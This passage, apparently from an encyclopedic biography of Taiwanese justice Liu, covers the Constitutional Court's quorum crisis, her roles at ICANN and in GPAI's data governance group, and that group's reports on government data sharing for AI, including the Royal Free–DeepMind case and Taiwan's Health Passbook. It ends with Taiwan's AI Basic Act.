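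The vote left the court with eight justices. Four days earlier, the legislature had passed an amendment requiring at least ten justices to take part in a case and nine to agree before the court could strike down a law. Legislators rejected a second group of nominees in July 2025, and by mid-November the court had gone more than a year without deciding the substance of a case, according to Lu's *The Vacuum of Constitutional Order in Taiwan* (2025).

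The court resumed its work by striking down the amendment in its first judgment of 2025. It found serious defects in how the legislature had passed the amendment and a violation of the separation of powers (Constitutional Court, *憲法法庭114年判決彙編暨重要裁定選編*, 2026). Yu Po-hsiang, who had argued the 2011 press-freedom case alongside Liu, wrote a concurring opinion.

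## International work on the internet, government data and AI

Liu's international work began with the internet. In her personal statement, she writes that she helped lay the groundwork for the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) in its founding years. ICANN coordinates domain names and numerical addresses so that a web address leads to the same site from any country. It began in 1998, the year after Liu finished her dissertation, as a private non-profit company in California rather than a treaty organisation. Because it makes many of its rules through contracts with the companies that run domain names, it was an early large test of self-regulation, a subject named in the title of her dissertation.

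Liu does not say what she did there. According to ICANNWiki, she often attends ICANN meetings and is involved with its committee for ordinary internet users and its body for national registries. ICANNWiki also lists her as a board member of the Taiwan Network Information Center, which runs the .tw domain. The page is undated and gives no dates for her service, so it is weak evidence for the board seat.

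### Joining GPAI as an individual

France and Canada proposed the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) at the G7 in 2018–19. It started in 2020 with 15 members and had nearly 30 by August 2024, according to Liu. Government representatives sit on its council, and experts in working groups do the research. Its members include Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not Taiwan.

Liu could still join GPAI because its experts serve as individuals. In the summer of 2021, GPAI held its first open call for experts to nominate themselves. Liu writes that it chose 15 people worldwide for three-year terms, and that she learned in December that she had been appointed to the data governance group. She says she took part under the nationality "Taiwan" and was the first expert from the Chinese-speaking world to receive such an appointment.

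These details of her selection come from her own account, but the OECD's page on the *Working Group on Data Governance* confirms that she was a member and a project co-lead. The page's summary of her project uses "Chinese Taipei" for Taiwan, though the project's own reports use "Taiwan".

Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may use which data, for what purpose and under whose supervision. Liu advised projects on privacy-enhancing technologies, the transparency of government algorithms, and rights in data that several parties generate together. She says the work took two to six hours of video meetings almost every week.

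From early 2023, her main task was to co-lead a project on governments as providers of data for AI. Her co-lead was Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance in India, and Avik Sarkar of the Indian School of Business joined them for the second phase.

Contracted research teams and invited specialists wrote the project's two reports, while the co-leads steered the work, so the reports are poor evidence of Liu's personal opinions. She says she brought in researchers from Academia Sinica's information law centre, and two of them helped write the first report. This may help explain why Taiwan became one of its case studies.

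### Four cases of government data sharing

*The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) examines when and how governments should share their data with outside AI developers. Governments hold records on health, schooling and income that private companies could not easily collect. Developers could use these records to detect disease earlier or direct aid to poor households. But people usually provide this information to get a service or because the law requires it, not to help a company build software.

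They describe four models. With open data, anyone may download and reuse the files, so the model does not suit personal records. In data stewardship, an intermediary manages access for the people whose data it holds. One form is a data trust, whose trustees have a legal duty to look after those people's interests. A public-private partnership lets a government and a company work together, but may give that company an unfair advantage over its rivals. Under a contract, a government can limit what a particular recipient does with the data, but only if the officials who draft it remember to include those limits.

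In the British case, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients in 2015 for an app to detect acute kidney injury. The records included those of people who had no such injury and people the hospitals were no longer treating. The agreement did not stop DeepMind from using the records for other purposes.

Both parties argued that patients had given implied consent because the app was part of their direct care. Adams and colleagues reject this, because the data was not originally shared to provide care. The data protection regulator, which nobody had consulted beforehand, found that the deal broke the law but imposed no fine.

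In 2021 the Nigerian government used satellite images and machine learning to find poor urban areas for emergency cash payments, then worked with banks and phone companies to reach residents. It had planned for survey officials to visit people and verify their circumstances, but automated nearly everything instead. As a result, people without phones could miss out, and many who received text messages suspected fraud and did not enrol.

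Colombia's farm data platform, Aclímate, raised fewer privacy questions because it relies on weather and crop data. The International Centre for Tropical Agriculture, a non-profit research organisation, combines climate records from the national weather institute with rice surveys and harvest figures from growers' associations. The platform estimates how likely the next six months are to be below, near or above average, and uses past records to turn those odds into possible daily weather. Crop models then help farmers choose seeds and planting dates.

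In 2014 rice growers in Montería and Cereté followed its advice not to sow in April and May, and avoided losses estimated at about $3.6 million. Adams and colleagues do not explain how this estimate was made. They recommend that hesitant governments start with non-personal data of this kind. They also warn that farmers with poor internet access may benefit least, and that tools designed to raise yields may encourage everyone to grow the same crop.

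Adams and colleagues draw eight principles from the cases. Governments should share data only if the public benefits, someone is accountable for the resulting AI, the people concerned can take part in decisions about their data, and the model is fair to communities. When governments share data, they should be open about it, keep the data secure, release no more than necessary, and protect privacy and other human rights.

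The principles can conflict, and the report does not rank them. The clearest conflict is over how much data to use, because AI developers often want it in bulk. The report also recommends that governments tell regulators about a project even when the law does not require it, and that people oversee automated decisions.

### A roadmap for officials

Rogerson, Rahim and colleagues (2024) turned these principles into a checklist in the project's second report, a practical guide with the same main title. The lead writers were from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Five legal scholars from Taiwan reviewed the text, including Liu Ting-chi, who had advised the Constitutional Court in the health insurance database case.

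A government team begins with an initial assessment of its own skills, the data systems it can use, and the relevant law. It then makes three decisions. The use case sets out the problem, the data needed and who will use them. The sharing mechanism determines how the data move and who controls access. The governance structure settles who is responsible once the scheme is running. The team faces the same five tests at each stage, divided into 30 questions, of which these are typical:

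| Test | Use case | Sharing mechanism | Governance structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Does the project address a clear public problem? | Does its funding spread the benefits fairly? | Who sets its direction, and is there a budget? |
| Community | Do developers want the data, and does the public support sharing? | Do the bodies holding the data agree on access? | Can affected groups reach those in charge? |
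| Law | Does the law permit it, and is all the data necessary? | Have the parties signed agreements? | Can people withdraw consent and seek redress? |
| Technology | Can developers use the data? | Can the data travel safely? | Can staff keep the system secure? |
| Ethics | Can the team reduce the risks? | Does access match the data's sensitivity? | Do people oversee algorithmic decisions? |

Rogerson and colleagues advise teams to settle each decision only when they can answer yes to every question. They also provide a sheet for comparing possible use cases, on which teams score each case from zero to three on nine questions. The total could mislead a careless team, because a project with no legal basis but full marks elsewhere would score 24 out of 27.

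A data-sharing law that protects privacy and a regulator able to enforce it come before all other conditions. A team with enough money and political support can hire engineers or buy servers, but it cannot pass a statute or create an independent authority. The regulator needs enough power that the government cannot ignore it, because the government releases the data. It also needs to understand AI and have staff available to advise the team. A law alone is not enough. Britain had one in the Royal Free case, but the regulator became involved only after the records had been handed over.

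Three governments tested a draft of the roadmap. Uruguay's digital agency chose health data for predicting disease and reading medical images. It compared several ways of sharing the data, then paused to consult the health ministry, which holds the records. Turkey had already chosen to use a shared data space for public bodies, and used the checklist to examine a plan for predicting workplace accidents.

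The Nigerian state of Jigawa considered health and education before choosing agriculture, where its data collection was furthest along. The state partly met the preconditions. Nigeria had a data protection law and a regulator by then, but the regulator was new and inexperienced, and Jigawa had no established data policies of its own. The team decided to start with a small project.

The pilots showed that officials could use the checklist to plan, but the report ends before any of the plans produced results, so there was no evidence from the pilots that it leads to safer sharing or better AI. Because time was short, the researchers consulted only people in government. Patients, farmers and companies could have raised different objections.

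GPAI's members did not approve the roadmap, which the experts had planned before GPAI partnered with the OECD in mid-2024. The first report likewise gives only the opinions of the experts involved, and neither document commits any government to follow its advice.

### Taiwan's Health Passbook

The project's Taiwanese case is the Health Passbook, an app that the National Health Insurance Administration launched in 2014 to let people see their own medical records. Few used it until the administration simplified the login in 2018 and, during the pandemic, added mask purchases and vaccination records. By June 2022 it had more than 10 million users. Users can also send their records to outside apps, some of which use AI. Adams and colleagues describe this feature in enough detail to follow it through the roadmap's three stages.

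At the use-case stage, the problem was that health apps could not get insurance records directly, which limited how well they could tailor their services. By December 2022, 149 organisations had applied to connect and 64 apps were available, but only about three in every thousand Passbook users (just over 30,000 people) had sent their records to an app.

The scheme relies on each user's consent, so it does not need the research exemption that the Constitutional Court upheld in 2022. Its ethical risks depend on the app. One company, Lydia.ai, used the records in an AI health index and worked with an insurer to help users choose and buy policies. Liu had warned in her early work that companies might pass personal profiles to insurers, though some customers may find Lydia.ai's service helpful.

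The mechanism keeps the government from sending records to companies. A user who wants to share data through an outside app first chooses in the Passbook which records to share and for how long. The administration checks the user's identity and sends an encrypted file to the user's phone. The outside app then obtains a key to open it. Developers must first pass a technical test, obtain a security certificate and submit a privacy policy, and the administration excludes companies with Chinese investment.

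The scheme's main weakness is supervision at the governance stage, because no independent body monitors what companies do with the records. Users must consent each time they share their data, and can later withdraw consent and ask a company to erase the data. The administration can cut off an app that goes beyond the agreed purpose.

Adams and colleagues also point out that consent is weaker than it looks, because people eager to use an app may skip the privacy policy and not realise that they have agreed to commercial AI development. Liu had made much the same objection to website privacy policies in 2001.

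Asking for consent also limits how useful the data are for AI. The 30,000 people who shared their records chose to use health apps, so they may differ from other patients. A company training a large model would also want many more people's records.

Adams and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could pool records in a data trust and protect them with techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to hide any one person's contribution. This would give researchers more data, but trustees would make some of the choices that patients now make themselves.

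### Liu's statements on AI and the AI Basic Act

In her personal statement, Liu argues that the Constitutional Court must think hard about how to defend democracy and human rights in an age of AI. She calls the wider subject "digital constitutionalism", the effort to apply constitutional values to digital technology and those who control it. She does not say how the court should decide particular disputes, such as whether an agency may use an algorithm to deny someone benefits.

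TVBS News reported that at her confirmation hearing in December 2024, Liu expressed concern about China's use of AI for "cognitive warfare", the usual term in Taiwan for operations meant to change what people believe. She wanted the legislature and the executive to respond together. TVBS mentioned no specific measures, so it is unclear how she would counter such operations without restricting lawful speech.

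Liu discussed international politics again on 15 May 2025, in a lecture on AI law at National Cheng Kung University. Her slides, *AI法制的現在與未來* (2025), begin with the question of whether the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) reflects a confrontation between countries. They quote GPAI's 2022 ministerial declaration, in which members supported the OECD's AI principles and opposed unlawful and irresponsible uses of AI. The slides still list Liu as director of her institute.

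Taiwan was then preparing its AI Basic Act. Legislators had proposed AI bills since 2019, according to *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (Chang Chung-hsin, 2026). The government published its own draft in July 2024, and the Cabinet approved a version in August 2025, according to *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* (Wang, 2025), an official's report on a conference trip. The legislature passed the act that December, and the president promulgated it on 14 January 2026. There is no known interview, column or testimony in which Liu comments on the final act.

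The act mainly imposes duties on the government and sets no fines for companies. The text published by the Presidential Office requires the government to create ways to open, share and reuse data for AI. It also calls for collecting as little personal data as possible and building privacy protection into systems from the start. When promoting reuse, the government must respect the constitutional right to privacy, and the act refers specifically to "non-sensitive" data. The roadmap is more cautious because it calls for officials to justify each project before they share anything.

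Government bodies that use AI must assess the risks and adopt rules or internal controls. The act lists human oversight among its principles, but it does not give people a right to refuse an AI decision, a possibility Liu had raised in her 2019 talk. Agencies have two years to bring their regulations into line with the act. If existing rules conflict, agencies should favour new technology and services, provided this respects the act's basic principles.

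Much therefore depends on the detailed rules. In July 2026 the digital ministry issued a framework that sorts AI risks into 20 types, covering technical faults, problems in use, and harm to society or the environment, according to CNA's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* (2026). Other ministries are to use it when they review their own rules. Impact assessments on children, human rights and gender each ranked deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) among the top three risks, as CNA's *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估 專家示警深偽風險高* (2026) reports.

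Health data will probably be an early test. In June 2026 the national AI strategy committee held its first meeting, chaired by Premier Cho Jung-tai, and chose health care, education, finance and the justice system as areas for demonstrating AI based on Taiwanese data, according to CNA's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026).
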